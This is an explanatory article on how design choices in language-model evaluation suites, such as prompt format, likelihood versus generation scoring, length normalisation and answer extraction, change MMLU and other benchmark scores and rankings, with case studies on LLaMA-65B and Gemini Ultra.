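# Design choices in language model evaluation suites and how they change reported scores

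## How an evaluation suite turns a model into a score

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token and adding it to the text. Researchers use benchmarks to test what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way to tell good answers from bad ones. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks with one set of rules for prompting, model access and scoring. It usually yields one number per benchmark and often an overall average. Developers quote these numbers when they launch a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

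A model's score depends on the rules of the evaluation as well as on the model. In 2023 a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, wanted to compare its own results with those of several published models but could barely reproduce any of the published scores. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, papers and marketing releases gave scores without the code used to produce them. A few of the scores looked doubtful, but most came from prompts or set-ups that gave the developer's own model its best chance.

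### The question and its prompt

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a much-quoted multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. An item of that general kind might concern a shopper, Mira, who needs 20 pens from a shop that sells them in packs of six. The model receives this item inside a prompt, the block of text that it has to continue. The plainest version uses answer-only prompting, which asks for the final answer with no written reasoning before it:

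```
Pens come in packs of 6. Mira needs 20 pens.
How many packs must she buy?
A. 3
B. 4
C. 5
D. 6
Answer:
```

The text ends with "Answer:", and whatever the model writes next counts as its reply. The correct letter is B, because three packs hold only 18 pens.

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt before the test question. Five examples make a prompt "5-shot", and a prompt with none is "zero-shot". With one example, the pen question looks like this:

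```
A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 15:00.
How long is the trip?
A. 50 minutes
B. 60 minutes
C. 70 minutes
D. 90 minutes
Answer: A

Pens come in packs of 6. Mira needs 20 pens.
How many packs must she buy?
A. 3
B. 4
C. 5
D. 6
Answer:
```

The train example mainly shows the model the answer format, a single letter immediately after the colon, and does little to teach arithmetic. The prompt is now few-shot, but it is still answer-only because it leaves no room for reasoning.

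Chain-of-thought prompting asks or shows the model how to write out reasoning steps before its answer. A suite can do this with a bare instruction such as "think step by step", or with solved examples that include the working:

```
A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 15:00.
How long is the trip?
A. 50 minutes
B. 60 minutes
C. 70 minutes
D. 90 minutes
Reasoning: From 14:10 to 15:00 is 50 minutes.
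Answer: A

Pens come in packs of 6. Mira needs 20 pens.
How many packs must she buy?
A. 3
B. 4
C. 5
D. 6
Reasoning:
```

A model computes each token from all the text before it, so the steps it writes affect the tokens that follow. The answer-only prompt makes the model choose a letter directly from the question, while the chain-of-thought prompt lets it first write that three packs hold 18 pens and then use that sentence in computing the letter. The benefit varies enough between models that Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open Chain of Thought Leaderboard* (2024) proposed ranking models by it, calculated as accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting minus accuracy without.

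### The model

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may well produce another question instead of an answer, because exam papers list one question after another. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. Developers usually start that training with written examples of good replies, and often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of the model's responses to train it further.

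The same prompt can suit one kind of model and cause problems for another. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, gave every model the same five solved examples per subject. Claude 3, an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic, replied in full sentences even though the answers in the examples were single letters, so Mai and Liang had to add an explicit instruction for it. Hugging Face notes that the format of IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "include keyword x", favours instruction-tuned models over base models.

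Tuning can also lower a score. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Hugging Face gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B 19.67 points and the instruction-tuned version 4.92, on a scale where guessing earns 0. In its post, Hugging Face raises the possibility that the tuning damaged some expert knowledge. The test format may instead suit the base version better, and one pair of scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

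The tester's access to the model also matters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set in training, anyone can download and run. The tester controls the software and can read the probability of every token. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer's product or programming interface, so they see only what that interface returns. Latent Space's 2024 podcast episode *Benchmarks 201* points out that the developer may also change the model behind the interface, so the same test can give different scores on different dates.

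### The output and its score

Likelihood scoring takes as the model's answer the option to which it gives the highest probability. Suppose that after the answer-only prompt the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.45, C 0.15 and D 0.10. The tester records B, a correct answer, and the model has not had to write anything. (Whether to compare the letters alone or the full text of each option is a choice of its own.)

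Generation scoring lets the model write text, extracts an answer from it and checks that answer. It suits chain-of-thought prompting because the model has to write its reasoning before it gives an answer to score. It also works on closed models. Earlier MMLU set-ups used token probabilities, but Mai and Liang moved away from them because many newer interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not supply them.

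The weak point is extraction. A model that replies "four packs" has solved the pen problem, but a program that looks for a letter will mark it wrong. Hugging Face ran into such faults more than once. On the first version of its leaderboard, the set-up for GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems, ended a model's reply at the first colon, which could cut off a wordy model before it gave its answer. Hugging Face found that some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored 0 on GSM8K and later did decently on a harder mathematics benchmark.

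A second fault, in the later version, affected far more models. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions after finding that its program had rejected correct answers to difficult mathematics problems because of their formatting. The models and questions stayed the same, but according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average score on the mathematics benchmark rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

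Once every item is marked, the suite averages the marks. Within a benchmark, this average is usually accuracy, the share of items the model got right. The score also depends on which items are included. Stanford's HELM suite has one leaderboard that covers all 57 MMLU subjects and another, HELM Lite, that covers five of them. Mai and Liang warn that a model's "MMLU score" often differs between the two.

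Averaging across benchmarks brings in another choice, because guessing is worth more on some tests than on others. In 2024 Hugging Face began to rescale each score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Hugging Face uses two imaginary models and two benchmarks to show how rescaling scores can change a ranking. One benchmark requires written answers, so guessing scores 0. The other offers two options per question, so guessing scores 50. Model A scores 0 and 52, an average of 26. Model B scores 10 and 40, an average of 25, so A ranks first. Rescaling sets the guessing level to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 100. A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40, which is below the guessing level, becomes 0. The averages are now 2 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks first.

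Some suites use a preference rating instead of an answer key. This is a score based on people's choices between two models' responses to the same request. It can cover requests with no single right answer, such as writing a poem or giving advice, but the result depends on who votes and what they ask.

### Four suites of May 2023

*Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new suite and contrasted it with three others prominent at the time. The suites make a convenient set because each produced scores in a different way.

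HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was the broadest of the four. It measures efficiency, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy, as Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* sets out. Fu and colleagues describe its prompting as mainly answer-only, although files that Stanford NLP hosts from a February 2024 release include chain-of-thought prompts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

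Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard grew out of a failed attempt to reproduce published scores, so it gave every model the same questions in the same order and used a fixed version of one harness. A harness is the software around a model that sets prompts, tools, retries and answer extraction during a test. The leaderboard accepted only open-weight models. Clémentine Fourrier, its lead maintainer, told Latent Space that her colleagues had chosen the first benchmarks by looking for those that appeared in every major paper.

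Chatbot Arena rates models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any request, receives replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published the first results in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) on May 3, a week after the site opened with a handful of open models. Vicuna, built by the Arena's own team, came first. Three weeks after those first results, the table in LMSYS Org's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) drew on 27,000 votes and also included closed models, with OpenAI's GPT-4 at the top.

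People disagreed from early on about how far to trust such votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper by the Arena team, found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Fourrier told Latent Space that arenas were "sociological experiments", more informative about what users like than about what models can do, and impossible to reproduce because nobody can reassemble the same voters and requests. Agreement with experts does not show that the votes measure ability, since experts too may prefer a confident wrong reply to a clumsy right one.

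Chain-of-Thought Hub was the narrowest suite, with six benchmarks that mostly require several steps of reasoning: GSM8K, MMLU, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult language and logic tasks), HumanEval (164 Python programming problems) and C-Eval (Chinese exam questions). Fu and colleagues used few-shot chain-of-thought prompts because both base and tuned models can follow solved examples. They marked only the final answer, arguing that a model whose steps are badly wrong rarely reaches the right result. This argument is plausible when the answer is a number, but weaker when the model chooses among four letters.

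| Suite | What it tests | Prompting | Access to models | Training of models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Wide range of tasks | Mainly answer-only | Open-weight and closed | Base and tuned | Program |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Knowledge and reasoning | Mainly answer-only | Open-weight only | Base and tuned | Program, by likelihood for MMLU |
| Chatbot Arena | Open conversation | Whatever users type | Open-weight and closed | Mainly tuned | Users' votes |
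| Chain-of-Thought Hub | Multi-step reasoning | Mainly few-shot chain-of-thought | Open-weight and closed | Base and tuned | Program, final answer only |

By late 2026 two of the four had stopped ranking new models. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) added a leaderboard of seven Arabic benchmarks to HELM in December 2025, but HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers look after the code and the old results stay up, but the leaderboards get no new evaluations. Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks on its leaderboard in June 2024, because models had reached the human baseline on several of them and some models had probably trained on the test questions. Two of the six replacements, BIG-Bench Hard and the hardest part of MATH, were benchmarks that Chain-of-Thought Hub had used a year before. In March 2025 a post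 by burtenshaw on Hugging Face's site announced the leaderboard's retirement, and the company's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an archived project with more than 11,000 evaluated models. Fu and colleagues planned to add models and datasets to Chain-of-Thought Hub, but it is unclear how long they kept it going after 2023.

Chatbot Arena's team turned it into a company in 2025, began to sell evaluations that September and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026, when it counted more than 5 million monthly users. By the end of June it had collected over 82 million votes, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualised revenue of $100 million from the paid service. Its customers include AI labs, the kind of company whose models the public leaderboard ranks. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes new measures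 besides votes, which cover factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks as agents.

### What the Hub's own table mixes

The results table in *Chain-of-Thought Hub* combines scores produced by different procedures, though it looks like the product of one. It lists 19 models against six benchmarks, and 69 of its 114 cells hold a score. Fu and colleagues measured 15 of those scores themselves and marked them with an asterisk. They copied the other 54 from papers, many written by the models' own developers, and ran a test only where they found no published figure. They explain that testing so many models took effort and that some, such as Google's PaLM, were not open to the public.

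The models are a mixture as well. Eight are base models, six have had supervised instruction tuning and five have had RLHF. No model has a score on all six benchmarks. A few rows give the flavour:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 92.0 (copied) | 86.4 (copied) |
| Claude v1.3 | RLHF | 81.8 (measured) | 74.8 (measured) |
| PaLM 2 | Base | 80.7 (copied) | 78.3 (copied) |
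| GPT-3.5 Turbo | RLHF | 74.9 (measured) | 67.3 (measured) |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 66.6 (copied) | 64.5 (copied) |
| LLaMA 65B | Base | 50.9 (copied) | 63.4 (copied) |

Fu and colleagues order the models by GSM8K score, which puts Claude v1.3 second, 1.1 points ahead of PaLM 2. But the Hub measured Claude's score itself, while PaLM 2's was published by Google, which made the model. On MMLU, PaLM 2 scores higher than Claude. According to Mai and Liang, OpenAI obtained GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4 with ordinary 5-shot prompting, so one of the best-known numbers in a chain-of-thought suite did not come from chain-of-thought prompting.

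Differences in set-up affect some of the paper's conclusions more than others. GPT-4 leads Meta's LLaMA 65B, which Fu and colleagues considered the strongest open model up to then, by 41 points on GSM8K, and a difference in set-up is unlikely to account for much of that. Their claim that RLHF distinguishes the leading models is less certain. They observe that five of their top six models had gone through RLHF, but the sixth-placed model, text-davinci-003, has no GSM8K score in the table. If that model is left out, sixth place goes to code-davinci-002, a base model.

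Their most hopeful conclusion was that good tuning might bring LLaMA 65B level with ChatGPT. They argued that it performed close enough to code-davinci-002, which they took to be the base model OpenAI had used to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. But the two base models are almost 16 points apart on GSM8K, and LLaMA 65B scores about half as much as code-davinci-002 on HumanEval. The argument rests largely on MMLU, where LLaMA 65B's 63.4 and code-davinci-002's 64.5 were both copied from papers by different teams.

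## LLaMA-65B on MMLU, one model with three scores

Meta's paper on LLaMA-65B, its largest open model of early 2023, reported an MMLU score of 63.4. The same model scored about 15 points lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user blamed the gap on the prompts, since Meta had not disclosed the ones it used. Another user ran the test with HELM and got roughly Meta's score.

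The gap affected which open model looked best. Falcon-40B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, had topped the leaderboard. According to Analytics India Magazine, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA, and Yao Fu, lead author of *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, then retested LLaMA with plain prompting.

Hugging Face evaluated LLaMA-65B on MMLU with three different programs. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports scores of 0.636 with the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU, 0.637 with HELM, and 0.488 with the evaluation harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. The leaderboard used the EleutherAI harness, so a developer who tested a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B there and compared the result with either of the other scores could have concluded that the training had gone wrong.

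### One question under three rules

All three programs put five solved examples before each question and ask for no reasoning. Here is an invented question in the layout of the original Berkeley code, without the examples:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school biology.

What makes bread dough rise?
A. Salt
B. Gas released by yeast
C. Gluten
D. Warm water
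Answer:
```

HELM writes "Question:" before the question and has one extra space in the opening line. The EleutherAI harness, in the version of January 2023, left out the opening line and put a heading above the options:

```
Question: What makes bread dough rise?
Choices:
A. Salt
B. Gas released by yeast
C. Gluten
D. Warm water
Answer:
```

The larger difference is in what each program reads from the model. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the word "The", 0.20 to B, 0.12 to C, 0.08 to D and 0.05 to A, with the remaining 0.25 spread over thousands of other tokens.

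The original code looks only at the four letters. B has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point.

HELM scores the text the model generates, so if the most probable first token is "The" instead of an answer letter, the model gets no credit. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote" but which ranks the right letter above the other three. Its answer is marked correct under the original MMLU code and wrong under HELM.

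The harness compares whole answers, each made of the letter and the text after it. To get the probability of such a string, the program multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it or, to avoid extremely small numbers, adds the logarithms:

log P(answer | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

This sum is the answer's log-likelihood. For simplicity, this example counts "C." as one token. If the model gives "Gluten" a probability of 0.90 after "C.", the whole answer has a probability of 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.108. The right answer, B, has four more tokens after its letter. If their probabilities are 0.75, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.091. The harness therefore picks C and marks the model wrong, although B was the most probable letter.

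### Correcting for length

B lost because it is long. Every probability below 1 has a negative logarithm, so each extra token pulls the total down. A common remedy is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens:

| Option | Tokens | Probability | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Salt | 2 | 0.045 | −3.10 | −1.55 |
| B. Gas released by yeast | 5 | 0.091 | −2.40 | −0.48 |
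| C. Gluten | 2 | 0.108 | −2.23 | −1.11 |
| D. Warm water | 3 | 0.065 | −2.74 | −0.91 |

The highest value wins, so the correction changes the model's recorded answer from C to B. (Hugging Face's post has the direction the wrong way round, and presents the division as a check on an advantage for longer answers.)

Dividing by the number of tokens creates a new problem because models split text into tokens differently. As EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out, two models could give every possible string the same probability and still get different scores. The harness therefore divides by the length in bytes, which for English text is nearly the number of characters. It reports accuracy without this correction as "acc" and with it as "acc_norm", so readers can't tell which score a paper quotes unless the paper specifies it.

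Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often overcorrects, replacing a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones. Oostermeijer's alternative computes the probability of each option under an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are. Across benchmarks, this method showed less length bias than either of the usual rules.

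### Cloze format and common wording

In each of the prompts above, the model sees all four options before it answers. This is the multiple-choice format. In cloze format the prompt holds only the question:

```
Question: What makes bread dough rise?
Answer:
```

The program adds "Salt" and computes its log-likelihood, then starts again with "Gas released by yeast", and so on. The model's input never includes the other options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to the evaluation of GPT-3, which scored much higher with it than with lettered options. The format suits a model that only continues text, but it cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", which has no meaning without the others.

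In cloze format, an option's wording also strongly affects its score. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well give a high probability to some kind of bath, but most of that probability goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets very little because people rarely write it, so a common word such as "cup" can score higher.

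Their remedy is to ask how much the question raises the probability of an answer, compared with a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". The measure is called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

Suppose the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.001 after the neutral prompt, and gives "whirlpool bath" 0.0005 and 0.000001. Under plain likelihood, the model's answer is "cup", which has the higher probability after the question. Under PMI, its answer is "whirlpool bath", because the question makes that option 500 times as likely, for a score of 6.21, but only doubles the probability of "cup", for a score of 0.69.

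Holtzman and colleagues tried these rules on the largest GPT-3 model without solved examples. On three of their benchmarks, three different rules came first:

| Benchmark | Plain likelihood | Divided by length | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

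On OpenBookQA, the choice of scoring rule changes the score by almost 25 points. PMI did best on most of the benchmarks tested, but a suite that applied it everywhere would have lowered the model's ARC-Easy score by 10 points. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that answer questions about images. Both PMI and length correction helped when the right answer was shorter and hurt when it was longer, with little or no gain on average.

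Gu and colleagues choose a correction for each benchmark. They use PMI where the answers contain unusual phrases, divide by the number of characters for most of the rest, and apply no correction to BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no". Dividing by characters gave some models a slightly higher BoolQ score, which they attribute to the coincidence that "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

Which format gives the higher score depends heavily on the model. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. The weakest eight scored close to chance in multiple-choice format but above chance in cloze format, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 in multiple-choice format and 69.0 in cloze. Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Its multiple-choice MMLU score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training text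 and then overtook its cloze score. Models seem to learn to answer by letter separately from learning the knowledge being tested.

Scores from the two formats have been published under the same name. Meta reported 78.6 for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge" using the multiple-choice format, while the Open LLM Leaderboard used the cloze format and reported 60.2 for the same model on a test with the same description.

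### Eight models, three rankings

The EleutherAI harness of January 2023 sat between these formats on MMLU. It showed the model every option, as in multiple-choice format, but scored the full text of the answer, as in cloze. Hugging Face ran eight base models through all three programs:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
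| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon-40B leads under the harness but comes third under the other two programs, behind both larger LLaMA models. Three models at the bottom of the ranking score barely above the guessing level of 0.25 when they have to choose a letter, but they gain 6 to 10 points when the program scores whole answers. Falcon-7B rises from last under the original code to fifth under the harness, although less than two points separate the last four models there, so their order means little.

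The weak models' gains fit what Gu and colleagues found. A model that has not learned to answer by letter can still assign a higher probability to the right text than to the wrong text. The strong models' losses are harder to explain. If a model already chooses the right letter, scoring the text after it cannot improve the answer, and differences in length and wording can make it wrong, as in the bread question. But that should have hurt Falcon-40B too, and it lost only 3 points against the original code while LLaMA-65B lost 15. Something particular to the LLaMA models may have contributed. In thomwolf's *MMLU blog post discussion*, Hugging Face staff mentioned in July 2023 that they had been debugging and were rerunning every LLaMA-based model.

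Small differences in the prompt probably also affected the scores. If the correct letter is the most likely of all tokens, it is also the most likely of the four letters, so with identical prompts, any answer counted as correct in HELM would also be correct under the original code. Yet Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points higher with HELM. The scoring rule cannot explain that gain, which must come from the wording, the order of the solved examples or some other detail, such as whether the program averages over questions or over subjects.

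### Why no rule is neutral

Hugging Face considered choosing the program with the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It wrote in its post that this was the original code, but the post's table shows HELM slightly ahead, with an average of 0.426 against 0.423. Hugging Face also worried that the original code gives weak models too much help, because it allows only the four letters as replies.

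Readers in the discussion thread disagreed about what a fair test would be. One argued that a model should get no credit for an answer it would never give in a chat, which favours HELM's rule. Another called that rule broken because chat models tend to reply in sentences, so nobody should expect the first token to be a letter. Both objections have merit, but they concern different abilities. HELM's rule tests knowledge together with the ability to follow a format, while the original code tests knowledge and assumes the format will be handled separately. Whole-answer scoring doesn't require the model to work by letter, but the length and wording of the answers can affect the score.

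Later comparisons have not found a scoring rule that works best in every case. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared five ways of reading an answer from four models, using questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. Scoring the labels worked best for three of the models, and letting the model write freely worked best for the fourth. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied scoring rules from school testing to 31 recent models. Giving credit for each wrong option that a model eliminates, or letting it try again after a mistake, changed the models' ranking more than rewording the prompt did.

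*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most drastic reversal. The paper compares six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training text, as a developer might do before choosing the text for a large model. One set-up used cloze format and measured accuracy. The other used multiple-choice format and averaged the probability of the right answer. The two set-ups ranked the models in largely opposite order, and the model that came first under one came last under the other. The set-ups also differed in length correction and in how they combined the tasks, so the format alone may not be responsible. Even so, the choice of set-up would have determined which text a developer used to train the large model.

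While Hugging Face was writing its post, volunteers changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original MMLU code. Hugging Face began recomputing its leaderboard scores with the new version so that LLaMA's score could be compared with the one in Meta's paper.

### When the first token is not the answer

The rule that the leaderboard adopted uses only the model's probabilities for the first token after the prompt. This works reasonably well for base models that have just seen five single-letter answers, but instruction-tuned models often begin with a sentence. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the replies that tuned models wrote and found that the scores heavily misrepresented the replies. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the tuned version of Google's Gemma 7B scored 30.2 on MMLU by its first token and 50.8 by its written answers. For a tuned Mistral 7B, the two scores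 were almost the same, 53.2 and 53.6, so a fixed correction would not make first-token scores accurate.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) describe two problems with scoring a model by its first token. If the model is about to write "I believe the answer is A", its most likely first token is "I", so the program compares answer letters that the model was not going to write at that point. If it is about to write "A possible answer could be C", the first token matches an answer letter, but that "A" is only an article. To prevent both problems, they started the model's reply with a phrase like "my answer is:" and read the next token. This raised Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score from 33.9 to 72.1. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead raised it to 70.2, so the low score came mostly from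 the format of the replies rather than the difficulty of the questions. The same instruction lowered Mistral Nemo 12B's score from 65.1 to 58.1, while starting the reply raised the MMLU scores of all eight models tested, though sometimes by less than a point.

A program that compares a fixed list of options always returns a result, and this can hide a complete failure. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models how many of a hundred readers would get a multiple-choice question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In 118 of 120 prompts, one Qwen3 model's likeliest next token was a letter from A to D, because it was about to answer the quoted question instead of giving a forecast. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring program still compared them and reported a forecast. Averaged over three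 Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted which questions a reader would get right no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of the permitted options before trusting a comparison between them, and they treat a typical total below one half as a warning. In the bread question, the four letters total 0.45, just below that threshold. A score can still be useful when the total is low. In another of their tests, the words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, yet comparing the two separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

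A space before the answer letter can also affect the score, because most models have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space before it. Guo and colleagues cite the finding in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that this choice can change accuracy by up to 11% and alter how models rank.

### When the program misreads the answer

Letting the model write its answer avoids the first-token problem, but extraction errors like those Hugging Face found in its mathematics tests also occur in multiple-choice tests.

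In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the scoring errors caused by fixed text patterns, using 36 instruction-tuned models and 15 benchmarks. They told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" and its answer, then scored the replies both with fixed patterns and with a language model that judged correctness. The language model agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time.

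On multiple-choice questions, the pattern-matching program lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places. Only half a point of that loss came from replies in which the program found no answer. The rest came from answers that it found but did not recognise as correct. For instance, an exact comparison with "B" rejects "B. Gas released by yeast". Gemma-3 4B kept almost the same score but climbed 6 places because other models fell. In mathematics, by contrast, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, 29 of them because it did not put its answer in the requested form.

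Differences in number formats between languages cause similar errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a widely available scoring script for a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. The script treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, a full stop separates thousands, so the script converts a correct answer of "1.000" (one thousand) to 1.

More careful extraction can remove most of the problem. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) applied several patterns in turn to 345,600 replies to a multilingual version of MMLU. Overall, 1.5% of replies had no extractable option, and no model exceeded 4.2%. The researchers had first used an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' replies, but went back to matching letters after human checks showed that the judge accepted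 too many wrong answers.

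## Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU, answer-only against chain-of-thought prompting

When Google announced its Gemini models on December 6, 2023, it reported MMLU scores of 90.0% for the largest, Gemini Ultra, and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test. MMLU's creators had estimated expert performance at 89.8%.

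GPT-4's MMLU score came from 5-shot prompting with no written reasoning, while for Gemini Ultra, Google generated 32 chains of thought for every question and combined their answers. A footnote on Google's product page mentioned that evaluations of earlier models used "different prompting techniques". Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives more detail. It labels each score with its method and includes Gemini Ultra's own 5-shot score, 83.7%, which is 2.7 points below GPT-4's.

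Gemini Ultra's lead over human experts was also small. Its unrounded score of 90.04 was 0.24 points above the expert level, a difference of about 34 of the 14,042 test questions. An equally large set of different questions of the same kind could easily have moved the score by that much.

### Voting and uncertainty routing

Greedy decoding, the simplest setting, always picks the model's most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same reply each time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs produce different chains of thought, which may end in different answers. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, ignores the reasoning in these chains and picks the most common final answer.

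Suppose a model's chains of thought reach the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. The right answer will usually win a vote of 32 chains, so voting is more accurate than using a single chain. If the chains instead reach the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer will seldom win. Voting therefore helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on the others.

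Google added a further rule, which it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought:

1. Sample 32 chains of thought and count their final answers.
2. If the leading answer's share of the votes is above a threshold, use that answer.
3. Otherwise, ignore the chains and use the greedy answer, which the model gives without any chain of thought.

Here is an invented example with four questions, ten chains for each and a threshold of 60%:

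| Question | Votes for A, B, C, D | Leading share | Majority answer | Greedy answer | Routed answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 8, 1, 0 | 80% | B | C | B | B |
| 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 40% | A | C | C | C |
| 3 | 3, 3, 0, 4 | 40% | D | B | B | D |
| 4 | 2, 1, 2, 5 | 50% | D | A | A | A |

Majority voting gets questions 1 and 3 right, and greedy answering gets 2 and 4 right. Routing gets three right because it switches to the greedy answer on questions 2, 3 and 4, where the majority is narrow. This corrects questions 2 and 4 but loses question 3.

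At a threshold of 0%, routing is the same as majority voting, and above 100% it is the same as greedy answering. Google chose each model's threshold using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions. On the validation questions, the best threshold scores at least as high as either simpler method, because both are among the possible settings.

### Four methods and two rankings

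Google's report contains enough numbers to compare the models under four methods. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's 5-shot score, and Google obtained the other GPT-4 scores itself:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, answer only | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| Greedy answer, no chain of thought | 84.0 | 84.2 | −0.2 |
| Majority vote of 32 chains | 85.0 | 87.3 | −2.3 |
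| Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 90.0 | 87.3 | +2.7 |

Gemini scores higher than GPT-4 only with uncertainty routing. Stanford's HELM team later criticised the comparison Google chose for its launch, which took Gemini's score from the last row and GPT-4's from the first.

Google's stated reason for routing is that chains of thought may do worse than a direct answer when a model is "demonstrably inconsistent". Routing and voting give the same answer whenever the chains agree strongly, so any difference between their scores must come from questions with split votes. Gemini Ultra scores 5 points higher with routing than with voting, so its greedy answers to those questions were right far more often than its majority answers, which fits Google's reasoning. GPT-4 scores the same with both methods, so its greedy and majority answers to those questions were right equally often.

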